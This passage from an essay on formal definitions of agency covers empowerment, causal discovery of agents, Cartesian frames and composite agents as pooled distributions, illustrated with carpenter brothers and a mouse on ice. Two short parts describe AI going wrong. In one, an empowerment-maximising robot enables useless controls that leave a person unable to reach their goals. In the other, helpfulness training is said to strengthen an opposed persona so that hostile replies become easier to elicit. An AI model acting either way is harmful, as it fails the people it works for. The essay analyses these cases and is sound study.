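empowerment + plasticity ≤ m,

where m grows with the length of the stretch and is limited by the number of possible observations or of possible actions, whichever allows less. The reason is a conservation law. The information that the two sequences share splits exactly into a part that flows from actions to observations and a part that flows back. If there are only two possible observations and two possible actions, the sequences can share at most 1 bit per step, and a bit that the agent sends out is one it can't take in.

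A mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever, illustrates the trade-off. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light follows a coin toss, so the mouse learns something new at every step but controls nothing. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light, so the mouse has full control but never finds out how the coin fell. The rooms in between shift gradually from one extreme to the other.

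Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent can't maximise both at once, which follows from the theorem. The limit matters only to a system that is close to it, so an agent further away can gain both, as a carpenter does when he wakes from a nap. The limit also applies to a single stretch of time, as Abel and colleagues point out, so the elder brother can spend the morning listening to customers and the afternoon cutting wood.

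The two-part test has some odd results as a definition of an agent. The test is symmetric, so if the elder brother has both quantities above zero with respect to his surroundings, his surroundings have both above zero with respect to him and also count as an agent. This is reasonable when the surroundings are Bob with a hand of cards, but less so when they are a shed full of damp timber. A thermostat in a draughty room also passes, because the temperature changes what the heater does and the heater changes the temperature. The van might pass if it rolled down a rutted lane with nobody in it, because the ruts would turn the wheel and the position of the wheel would affect which ruts came next.

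The definition can also exclude too much. In a perfectly predictable environment, every system has zero plasticity, since observations that could not have been different carry no information. A carpenter who adjusts each cut to the grain of the wood would not count as an agent if physics fixed the grain and everything else in advance. Abel and colleagues discuss this result and suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that forgets can be uncertain even about a predictable world. But this measure again requires examining the agent's internal workings.

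### Influence and getting what one wants

Empowerment takes no account of what the agent would like to happen. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with a measure that does. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham had proposed to start from a list of goals a person might have and ask, for each one, how likely the person would be to reach it if they tried. Write C(g) for that probability. The person's *individual power* is then

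log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals on the list and the exponent ζ, which is at least 1, sets how much reliable success counts against a spread of uncertain chances. Someone who could reach any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

To connect this with empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce *goal revelation*, which is how much an onlooker could learn from the course of events about which goal the person was pursuing. They then prove a chain of inequalities:

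a floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence actually exercised ≤ empowerment.

A person with very low empowerment can't have much goal-based power. If people usually achieve their goals, and no course of events satisfies two goals at once, an onlooker can generally infer the goal from the result. A goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the result can't carry more information about the goal than about those actions. Empowerment is the maximum information the result can carry about the actions, taken over all ways of choosing them, including the person's actual way. It must therefore be at least as large as the information the result carries about the goal. For example, someone who can reach any of four separate goals for certain must have at least 2 bits of empowerment.

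High empowerment does not guarantee that an agent can reach its goals, though. In one example, a robot decides which of a person's controls will work. The person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. If the robot enables a board of seven switches that don't affect any goal, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That gives 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot reach any goal. If the robot enables the controls that matter, the person can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That gives only thirteen possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot built to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore enable the useless board. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

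The same can happen in the workshop. If the timber is locked away and there is a heap of offcuts on the floor, the elder brother might be able to arrange the offcuts in a thousand patterns, which is about 10 bits, and still be unable to make a table.

Goal revelation can also go wrong. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the intended one nine times in ten and otherwise visibly fails. An onlooker learns 0.9 bits about the goal, as with the flickering lamp. If the connections are swapped, so that trying for either goal delivers the other, the onlooker still learns 0.9 bits because the results identify the goal just as well, but the person never gets what they want. The floor based on individual power drops from 0.53 bits to zero. It is 0.53 bits before the swap because, if we know only that people succeed nine times in ten, the failures might look just like success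 at the other goal. The interface would then be like the switch that does the opposite one time in ten, which has a capacity of 0.53 bits.

The paper discloses that Claude, a language model, did the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction. Both examples are small enough to check by hand.

To test whether these cases were too contrived to matter, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which the person makes a single choice among eight actions and has five possible goals. Situations with more empowerment tended to have more goal revelation and a higher floor. But the same situation had the most empowerment and the most revelation in only 57.8% of the environments, and the same situation had the most revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%. These environments favoured agreement between the measures, since every outcome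 was somebody's possible goal and no controls were swapped.

Empowerment measures something an agent needs in order to get what it wants, but it is a poor substitute for measuring whether the agent can get it. The result of the goal-based measure, however, depends on which goals we list. For the elder brother, we can make a reasonable start with tables, chairs and retirement, but for the firm we would first have to decide what it could want. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates empowerment for several agents at once, and in that calculation the second brother's actions count as interference in the elder brother's channel.

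## Influence that the system itself responds to

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation the system can recognise. For example, if the timber yard moves, the younger brother will turn right at the junction instead of left.

One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would change its price. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if somebody fitted a wider pipe. Both affect what happens, but only the firm's behaviour depends on the effect it has.

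This helps with two of Filan's cases. If his employer began to pay him extra for every week he was ill, his liver would still keep him well, even though he would earn less that way, so the liver isn't an agent that pursues money. The Go player would start giving territory away if the rules changed so that the smaller territory won. He would do this whether or not Shin was standing behind him.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, separates influence from adaptation using the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. He has influence because turning the sprinkler on or leaving it off affects how green the grass is. He also adapts, because he would stop watering if the grass no longer needed it. The post treats this adaptation as the most important feature of a goal-directed agent.

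Laurent Orseau and others earlier proposed counting a system as an agent if knowing its objective allowed a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent. It also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description is already as short as it can be, even though such a system can change its choice when circumstances change.

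### Two layers of variables

The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from A to B if changing A changes B while everything else stays fixed. It then adds a *mechanism variable* for each variable, describing how that variable depends on the ones with arrows into it. For example, the mechanism for the van's direction is the steering linkage, which determines how the direction depends on the angle of the steering wheel. The mechanism for the wheel's angle is the driver's policy.

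An intervention can therefore change either a single event or a mechanism. If someone grabs the wheel on one trip, they change a single event, and the younger brother can't plan for it. Refitting the linkage so that the wheel works backwards on every trip changes a mechanism, and after a few junctions the brother will turn the wheel the other way.

Causal modellers usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, air temperature falls with altitude in the same way whether a country is mountainous or flat. Agents violate this assumption, as when the driver's policy changes because the steering has changed. The algorithm searches for such violations.

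It takes the variables in pairs, mechanisms included. It varies one member of the pair, holds everything outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow if the other member responds. Then it examines each arrow that runs from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V, using two checks:

- It cuts W off from everything W affects. If V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's, then W matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
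- It cuts V off from everything V affects. If V's mechanism now stops responding, then it was responding because of what V brings about.

An arrow that passes both checks is *terminal*. The algorithm labels V a decision and W a utility, a variable that the decision aims to influence. Variables with no terminal arrows are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

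### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left. The mouse's choice D affects its position X, and its position affects U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the floor (p) and the placement of the cheese (q).

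A mouse that sets off right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Setting off left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. The same sum for other settings gives these results:

| p | q | Cheese if it sets off right | Cheese if it sets off left | Best choice |
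|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

When p is 0.25, the mouse usually slips to the side opposite the one it heads for, so it does best by setting off away from the cheese. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about each change will switch direction when p or q crosses one half. The algorithm therefore draws arrows to the mouse's policy from both the slipperiness and the placement of the cheese. But if the experimenter only raises p from 0.75 to 0.95, going right is still best, and the mouse behaves exactly as a mouse with a fixed habit would.

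The next step is to check which arrows are terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut, and the policy still responds to where the cheese is. If the experimenter instead carries the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses, the mouse has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. The arrow from the cheese is therefore terminal.

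The arrow from the slipperiness disappears if the experimenter hands out cheese without regard to where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. So the algorithm labels the mouse's choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the mouse's position a chance variable.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the true graph under five assumptions. First, after every change of mechanism, each agent adopts the policy with the best expected result, given what the other agents do. Second, an agent with several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order, so its behaviour doesn't change arbitrarily. Third, the experimenter can make any variable depend in any way on the variables that feed into it. Fourth, only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows running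 into them. Fifth, each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and includes at least one decision and one utility.

Real mice don't always find the best policy. The algorithm can still find decisions under weaker conditions if the model includes the decision's goal, or an intermediate step towards it, and the experimenter can make changes that matter to the agent and that the agent can respond to. But under these conditions it may also mislabel some other things as decisions.

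The assumption about terminal arrows, that only decisions respond in the way the algorithm detects, comes close to restating the definition. The theorem shows that the procedure applies the definition correctly, but it can't show that the definition matches what we ordinarily mean by an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describe the result more cautiously than they did in 2022, as a way to discover agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

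The original paper also gives cases where the assumption about connected groups fails. A robot assistant and the person it helps may share a single utility, and the algorithm then assigns all their decisions to one agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent altogether. Suppose the elder brother sharpens the younger's saw because he expects the younger to respond by working in a way that suits him. His choice affects what he wants only through his brother's policy. The assumptions exclude this kind of strategy, so the algorithm would label the sharpening a chance variable.

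### An actor and its critic

Machine-learning researchers often build a system from two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action would bring. In the paper's model, the actor's score is the reward that the critic predicted for the chosen action. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the prediction, so it is highest when the prediction is right.

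If customers tire of tables, the elder brother revises his forecasts. If we hold those forecasts fixed, the younger brother keeps making tables, because his score depends only on them. The algorithm finds the same pattern in the machine. The critic responds directly to a change in how actions affect the world, while the actor responds only through the critic. The algorithm counts two agents because each has its own utility and no terminal arrow connects them. Neither utility is the actual reward.

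Paul Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw the system with only the critic as an agent. The usual analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, but in practice it plainly is. Running the experiments would correct the diagram by showing that the actor's choice is also a decision.

But if the model includes only the action, its result and the reward, and leaves out the critic and its predictions, the algorithm finds one agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this description accurate too, but coarser. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond later worked out when it is legitimate to replace several agents with one in this way. In the forum discussion of the 2022 paper, Zachary Kenton wrote that he expected a coarser model would still show whether any agency was present,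 but not how many agents there were. He had no results to support this.

### Caps, thermostats and steering wheels

The bottle cap fails the test because it would not change if somebody reshaped the bottle's neck so that the cap let the water out. The land mine with a fixed trigger fails for the same reason.

For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent either. But it responds when someone turns its knob, which seemed a good test for whether a system has preferences. The algorithm's second check explains why the thermostat can pass that test without being an agent. If we unplug the heater, the switch no longer affects the room, but turning the knob still changes the temperature at which the thermostat switches. Its response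 to the knob therefore doesn't depend on the switch's effect on the room.

The empty van fails the new test too. If a mechanic reverses the steering linkage, the wheel stays where it is, but when the younger brother is driving, it soon starts turning the other way. The van rolling down a rutted lane might have passed the test based on empowerment and plasticity, but it fails this one because the ruts would push the wheel in the same way after the mechanic's work. The new test measures the right thing about the chooser without requiring us to examine its internal workings.

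*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition but also requires the system to act towards an objective and to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. This makes the definition depend on internal structure again. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that adaptation itself requires a model of causes. If so, we may be able to infer that representation from a system's behaviour instead of having to look for it inside the system.

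Miehling and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. In their classification, a thermostat doesn't adapt, a robotic gripper adjusts its grip after failures, and a person can reconsider how they learn. The algorithm gives only a yes or no for each variable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to how many kinds of change.

### The cap and its manufacturer

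Whether the cap counts as an agent is less clear when we also consider its manufacturer. If this year's caps leaked, customers would complain and the manufacturer would give next year's caps a better thread. The cap and its manufacturer therefore adapt as a combined system, even though the cap alone does not.

Kenton and colleagues accept the parallel conclusion for thermostats. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, for trained AI systems, the paper counts the training process as part of an agent, but in general not the finished policy, which no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering where a system came from may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness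 to whatever made them.

Which variable gets the label depends on what else is in the model. The paper shows this with a thermometer and its blueprint, and the same reasoning applies to the cap. Suppose the model contains the drawing of the cap, the finished cap and whether the water stays in. The designer would draw something else if a different shape kept the water in, so the drawing is a decision and the water is a utility. If we leave out the drawing, the shape of the finished cap becomes the decision, because it still changes when the requirements change, although the reason is now outside the model. If we keep the drawing but leave out the water, the drawing is a decision the designer makes to get a particular shape of cap.

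Kenton and colleagues find none of the corresponding descriptions of the thermometer unreasonable. Each reflects a real decision. But someone who calls the shape of the cap a decision and forgets about the manufacturer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the plastic made it.

The answer also depends on how long we wait. If a cap leaks, its design stays the same during an afternoon's experiment, but over a year stores fill with better caps. MacDermott and colleagues similarly compare a person who puts on a coat in cold weather with a species that evolves warmer fur over many generations. When people become immune to a virus, the virus population can change over a season, even though no single particle adapts.

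We can't avoid this by keeping every experiment short, because an agent has to find out about a change before it can respond. We can tell a carpenter that the steering now works backwards, but a mouse has to learn about the ice by slipping on it. A short test would therefore exclude the mouse along with the cap, and a long one would give the manufacturer time to act.

A better approach is to include the manufacturer in the model and hold its policy fixed. The cap then stops responding, however long we wait, and we attribute the decision to the designer. A person would still respond even if we held evolution and upbringing fixed. We could say that something is an agent in its own right if it still counts as an agent when we add its makers to the model. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, suggested something similar in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post. He wanted to distinguish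 "proper agents" from things like thermostats that inherit their agency from whoever made them, though he called his thoughts on this half-developed.

This works well for the cap but leaves trained AI systems harder to classify. A language model's internal settings may stay fixed after training, yet it can change its approach mid-task when something stops working. We could call this a new policy or the same fixed rule applied to new information. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule itself counts.

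They argue that every ingredient of agency depends on such choices, including where to draw the boundary and which goals count as meaningful. Kagan and colleagues reply that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and so not an objective feature of a system.

I don't think the second conclusion follows. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet the van has a definite speed once we choose the frame. Likewise, the experiment has a definite result once we fix the variables, the interventions and the time allowed. But physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact definition of a frame and no defensible rule for choosing one.

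### What counts as a policy

Ryan Carey, another commenter on the forum post, thought the definition worked well on diagrams that already separated mechanisms from events, but he worried about how to make that separation in a physical system. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions had objectively right answers. In his view, the paper did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to provide a procedure for identifying them.

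Everitt agreed that the method depends on this division, and pointed to an appendix that derives it from a repeated game. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Their policy and the machines' odds are fixed during each round, but the payout they see can change their policy before the next one. So we can treat whatever stays fixed during a round as a mechanism, and whatever happens in the round as an event. He thought the reflex and the ant both reflected decisions by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects its designers' decisions.

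The repeated game resolves Carey's question for the mouse, which learns slowly over many similar trials, but it helps less with people. Another reader of the post by Kenton and colleagues objected that someone who can reflect may change policy after a single event, and that other people can take this into account when they plan. If the younger brother nearly hits a lorry, he may drive differently for the rest of the trip, so his policy is not fixed for the whole trip. One could divide the trip into shorter rounds, but would then have to decide how short to make them.

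The same reader complained that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. Everitt thought the experiments were valuable mainly because someone could run them in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise. He did not claim to have an algorithm that could list all the agents in an environment. That seems a fair defence of the definition, though it is more modest than the paper's talk of discovering agents from empirical data.

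### Whether goals come back in

Defining agents by their influence was meant to let us recognise them without first knowing what they want. The causal definition allows this, since the experimenter doesn't have to know in advance which variables are decisions or what they aim at. But the algorithm produces utilities as well as decisions, and the proof assumes that agents choose the best policy according to those utilities. The definition therefore still depends on goals, but the experimenter infers them from an experiment instead of guessing.

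The experiment also addresses an objection to other goal-based definitions of agents. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable is trivially an agent if we assign it a constant utility, because any behaviour is optimal if all outcomes are valued equally. They exclude such cases by requiring behaviour to differ in at least two settings, and the algorithm likewise finds a utility only where a policy changes.

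Labelling a variable a "utility", however, doesn't show which of its values the agent prefers. A mouse that hated cheese would adjust to the ice and the cheese just as carefully as one that loved it, and the algorithm would draw the same graph for both. We would have to see which way each mouse went to tell them apart. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a function that assigns values to outcomes, separate from the variable it depends on. In their example, two agents both care about the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible.

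The brothers could disagree about tables in the same way. Suppose the elder wants the firm to finish as many tables as possible, the younger wants it to finish as few as possible, and the model records only how many it finishes. Both would change their policies if their work affected that number differently, so terminal arrows would run from the number to both policies. The algorithm would then treat the brothers as a single agent.

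## Agents that contain other agents

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns each decision in a model to exactly one agent. It can identify two brothers as separate agents or their firm as a single agent, but it can't represent the brothers as agents inside a firm that is also an agent. Representing both requires a theory of how one agent can contain another.

### What the theory should do

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) sets three requirements for such a theory. The requirement that excludes most candidates is that the whole and its parts should be the same type of mathematical object. Kulveit gives the example of a theory that fails because its agents vote and the result is a "contract". A contract is not an agent, so we can't apply the theory again one level up. If the brothers' firm is the same type of object as a brother, it can join a trade association just as a brother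 joined the firm.

Kulveit also wants the theory to be able to describe real situations, such as conflicts between levels or a composite that gains agency by taking it from its parts. He wants the theory's objects to represent something like goals and beliefs.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit gives Filan the example of a cult to show why it is hard to detect when a group reduces its members' agency. The members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, but they approve of what they are doing and their preferences now match the group's, so comparing preferences doesn't reveal a problem. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members gain.

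Kulveit thinks existing theories cover only parts of this. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory studies how members' preferences combine into a group's, as in voting, but it can't easily express influence in the other direction, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. A market and its traders affect each other, but he finds buying and selling too narrow a set of interactions. He also has no satisfactory account of what separates a composite agent from a crowd. In practice, he asks whether Dennett's intentional stance is useful for both the group and its members.

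Some readers doubted that the project was worthwhile. One argued that agents are a very poor model for the parts of a human mind, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. This reader expected the first general AI systems to have separate components that weren't agents either. Kulveit replied that he expected such systems to be composite, much as a human mind is. Both were stating expectations, so the exchange didn't settle much. The objection also doesn't apply to the brothers' firm, whose parts are plainly agents. Another reader raised a concern that does apply to firms as well as minds. In physics, the rules that hold at a small scale can break down at a larger one, so it may be a mistake to insist that agents and their parts follow the same rules.

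A reviewer of the post thought the useful question was when we can regard a group as a single agent, and offered a deliberately simple test. A choice can express an intention if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose each brother independently chooses the wood for his half of a table. He can pick oak, pick pine or toss a coin to decide, and both brothers toss coins. The elder could have a reason to do so if he wants the halves to match but believes that his brother will foresee any definite choice and pick the other wood. Tossing a coin would then give him a match half the time, while a definite choice would never give him one.

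The pair can't have such a reason if nothing else is uncertain. Two coin tosses make the four combinations equally likely, so the expected value of tossing is the average of their values, and choosing at least one of them outright must be as good. Each brother's choice can therefore express an intention even though their joint choice can't. If both pick oak without tossing coins, their joint choice can express an intention too.

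### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from the tables that decision theorists use. A *Cartesian frame* is such a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and the resulting world in each cell. Formally, it is a triple (A, E, ·), where a · e is the world that results if the agent chooses a from A and the environment supplies e from E.

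Suppose the elder brother chooses the wood and the younger chooses whether to make a table or a chair. Neither of them controls whether a buyer comes. The firm's frame then has four rows and two columns:

| The firm's options | A buyer comes | No buyer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Oak table | oak table sold | oak table unsold |
| Oak chair | oak chair sold | oak chair unsold |
| Pine table | pine table sold | pine table unsold |
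| Pine chair | pine chair sold | pine chair unsold |

Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows that match in every cell as a single option, and do the same with columns. An agent's options therefore depend on how finely we describe the worlds. If we ignore the wood, the rows for the oak table and the pine table become identical, and the elder brother no longer has a choice that makes a difference. If we record only whether something sold, the firm has no such choice either.

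Now suppose the firm promises to use only oak. Its environment stays the same, but it loses two rows:

| The firm's options after the promise | A buyer comes | No buyer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Oak table | oak table sold | oak table unsold |
| Oak chair | oak chair sold | oak chair unsold |

The firm after the promise is an *additive* sub-agent of the firm before the promise, because adding back the missing options restores the original firm. This use of "sub-agent" is broader than usual because it can relate an agent to its own later self.

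The elder brother also has two options, but his brother's choice now belongs to his environment:

| The elder's options | Table, buyer | Table, no buyer | Chair, buyer | Chair, no buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | oak table sold | oak table unsold | oak chair sold | oak chair unsold |
| Pine | pine table sold | pine table unsold | pine chair sold | pine chair unsold |

He is a *multiplicative* sub-agent of the firm, because each of the firm's options is a pair that combines one choice by each brother. If X is the set of the elder's options, Y the set of the younger's and Z the set of things the buyer might do, then

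the firm's frame = (X × Y, Z) and the elder's frame = (X, Y × Z).

If we treat the elder brother as the agent instead of the firm, Y moves from the agent's side to the environment's side, and the worlds stay the same. In the elder's frame, his brother and the buyer are both part of the environment.

The younger brother's frame is easy to confuse with the firm's frame after its promise, because both choose between a table and a chair. But the firm is now certain to use oak, whereas the younger brother may end up making a pine table because his brother still chooses the wood. His frame therefore contains all eight worlds, while the firm's frame after the promise contains only four.

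In general, one agent is a sub-agent of another if we can build its table in two steps. First, the smaller agent's option and some further choice by its surroundings determine what the larger agent does. Then the larger agent's option and the outside environment determine the world. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can always break this relation down into a commitment by the larger agent, followed by singling out one member of what remains, though either of these may change nothing.

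For example, suppose the firm rules out pine chairs but nothing else. If the elder brother picks oak, the younger can still make a table or a chair, but if the elder picks pine, the younger has to make a table. The elder is a member of the firm that results from this commitment. He isn't a multiplicative sub-agent of the original firm, because no choices by the two brothers can now lead to a pine chair. He isn't an additive one either, because his brother's choice is still part of his environment.

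The sub-agent relation is also transitive. If a personal assistant is a sub-agent of the sales department, and the sales department is a sub-agent of the corporation, then the assistant is a sub-agent of the corporation.

This calculus doesn't determine what counts as an agent. If we swap the rows and columns of the firm's table, the buyer becomes the agent and the firm becomes the environment. That seems reasonable for a buyer, but the same swap on a table whose columns are rain and sunshine would make the weather an agent. Frames describe how agents fit together only once someone has decided what the agents and their options are. Empowerment likewise requires someone to supply the list of actions.

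Frames also leave out probability. The elder's frame shows that choosing oak may lead to a table or a chair, but it can't show that his brother nearly always makes chairs. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and a proper theory of utility to later work, and they expect utility to be easier to add. In one of their examples, the cells contain numbers for how much a driver likes each result. Assigning such numbers is harder for a composite, since the firm and both brothers share the same cells and may each need a different number.

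Kulveit similarly complains that we can't use frames to express that a cult wants its members to be more cultish, because frames don't include goals or desires. He had hoped someone would extend them to allow this, but he told Filan that no one seemed to have done so.

### Composites as pooled distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, include goals in their definition of an agent. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on those the agent favours and tries to bring about. For instance, an agent that likes cats gives high probability to seeing itself stroke one. The work is about neural networks, but the mathematics applies to any collection of agents that we can describe this way.

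A composite is then a weighted geometric average of its members:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i assigns to outcome o, the weights βᵢ sum to 1, and dividing by Z makes the composite's probabilities sum to 1. The composite is therefore a probability distribution over outcomes, like each of its members.

Suppose the elder brother wants to retire and close the firm, and the younger wants to make chairs, but both could live with making tables. With equal weights, the firm favours tables:

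| | Close the firm | Make chairs | Make tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Younger | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Firm | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

So a composite can favour something that is none of its members' first choice, but it can't reverse a ranking they all agree on. If both brothers preferred chairs to tables, the firm would too, whatever the weights. This rules out a firm that keeps making tables for the sake of its loan when everyone in it would rather make chairs, unless we count the lender or the loan contract as a member.

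#### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues ask whether the members are better off in the composite than alone. They score each outcome for member i by log Pᵢ(o), so an outcome scores higher the more the member favours it. The member gains if its average score is higher when outcomes follow the composite's distribution than when they follow its own:

Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

The main theorem concerns when all members can gain at once. If there are only two possible outcomes and two members have different distributions, neither can gain unless the other loses. With three or more outcomes, there are groups in which every member gains. If the composite is an ordinary weighted average instead of a geometric one, no such group exists, however many outcomes there are.

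Suppose the firm can make only tables or chairs, and the elder gives tables a probability of 0.9 and the younger 0.8. With equal weights, the firm's probability for tables is about 0.86. Both men favour tables, so each scores higher as tables become more likely. The younger gains because 0.86 is more than his 0.8, but the elder loses because it is less than his 0.9. If one favoured tables and the other chairs, both would lose, since the firm's probability always lies between theirs.

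With a third outcome, they can agree about their favourite while disagreeing about the rest:

| | Table | Chair | Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Younger | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Firm | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

The geometric average of 0.08 and 0.02 is 0.04. Before we rescale, the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04, which add to 0.98. Dividing by 0.98 raises the probability of a table above the 0.90 that each brother gave it. The elder's average score, using natural logarithms, rises from −0.375 to −0.360. The younger's rises by the same amount, because his numbers are the elder's with chairs and benches swapped. An ordinary average would give 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and each brother's score would fall to −0.417.

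The paper's formula for the gain explains the difference:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the composite's distribution is from the member's. In the example, the elder's gain is 0.375 − 0.339 − 0.020, or about 0.016. He gains because the firm is more predictable than he is, by more than enough to make up for the distance between them. An ordinary average can't do this for everybody, since it is at least as uncertain as its members are on average.

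For some groups, no choice of weights works. Suppose the elder assigns a probability of 0.8 to tables and 0.1 to each of the other two outcomes, while the younger assigns 0.8 to chairs and 0.1 to each of the others. For both to gain, the firm would have to make tables with a probability above 0.8 and chairs with a probability above 0.8, which is impossible because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

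However, "gain" is a strange word for what this score measures. Even in the successful example, the elder would score −0.105 if a machine made tables and nothing else, which is far better than he does in the firm. So his own distribution isn't the best one for him by his own score. Some of the apparent benefit of cooperation comes only from making his favourite outcome more certain, which could be done without his brother.

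The score also uses one number for both how much an agent values an outcome and how likely the agent thinks it is. A man who longs to retire but knows that the loan will keep him working should give retirement a high value and a low probability. Lee and colleagues' basic definitions allow for this by keeping welfare separate from belief, but the theorem about two and three outcomes applies only when welfare is the logarithm of belief.

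#### Members of members

When a member gains from joining a group, its own parts do not necessarily all gain. Lee and colleagues prove this in general. As an example, we can split the elder from the last table into two drives with equal weight. The first gives tables, chairs and benches the probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001, and the second gives them about 0.660, 0.047 and 0.293. Their geometric average is the elder's original distribution, so the firm is unchanged. When the elder joins the firm, his own score rises as before, but the first drive's score falls from −0.331 to −0.473.

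This is the sort of conflict between levels that Kulveit wants a theory to describe. But we made up the two drives, and could have made up others. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different members, from two up. A successful split is therefore no evidence that the parts exist, so the theorem gives a reader who doubts that minds contain agents no reason to change their view. We do have independent reasons to pick out the two brothers in the firm.

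The same caution applies to the paper's main example, about language models. Suppose training strengthens a helpful persona but must keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was before. If that limit is tight enough, and no persona that pushes behaviour in the same direction loses weight, an opposed persona must gain weight to compensate. Lee and colleagues offer this as an explanation for reports that training a model to be helpful can make hostile replies easier to elicit. They add that "persona" is a heuristic name for a component of the probability model, and that this component need not match anything identifiable inside the network.

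### Nested active inference

Kulveit has more hope for mathematics based on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that also expresses goals as predictions. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what a person is about to sense. If a prediction is wrong, the person can revise it or act to make it come true. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds can make that happen by picking one up. Evolution has fixed some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, so firmly that evidence doesn't change them, and these work as goals.

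In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) presents perception, learning and planning as ways to reduce a single quantity, *variational free energy*. Roughly, this quantity is low when a model fits the observations well without moving far from its earlier assumptions.

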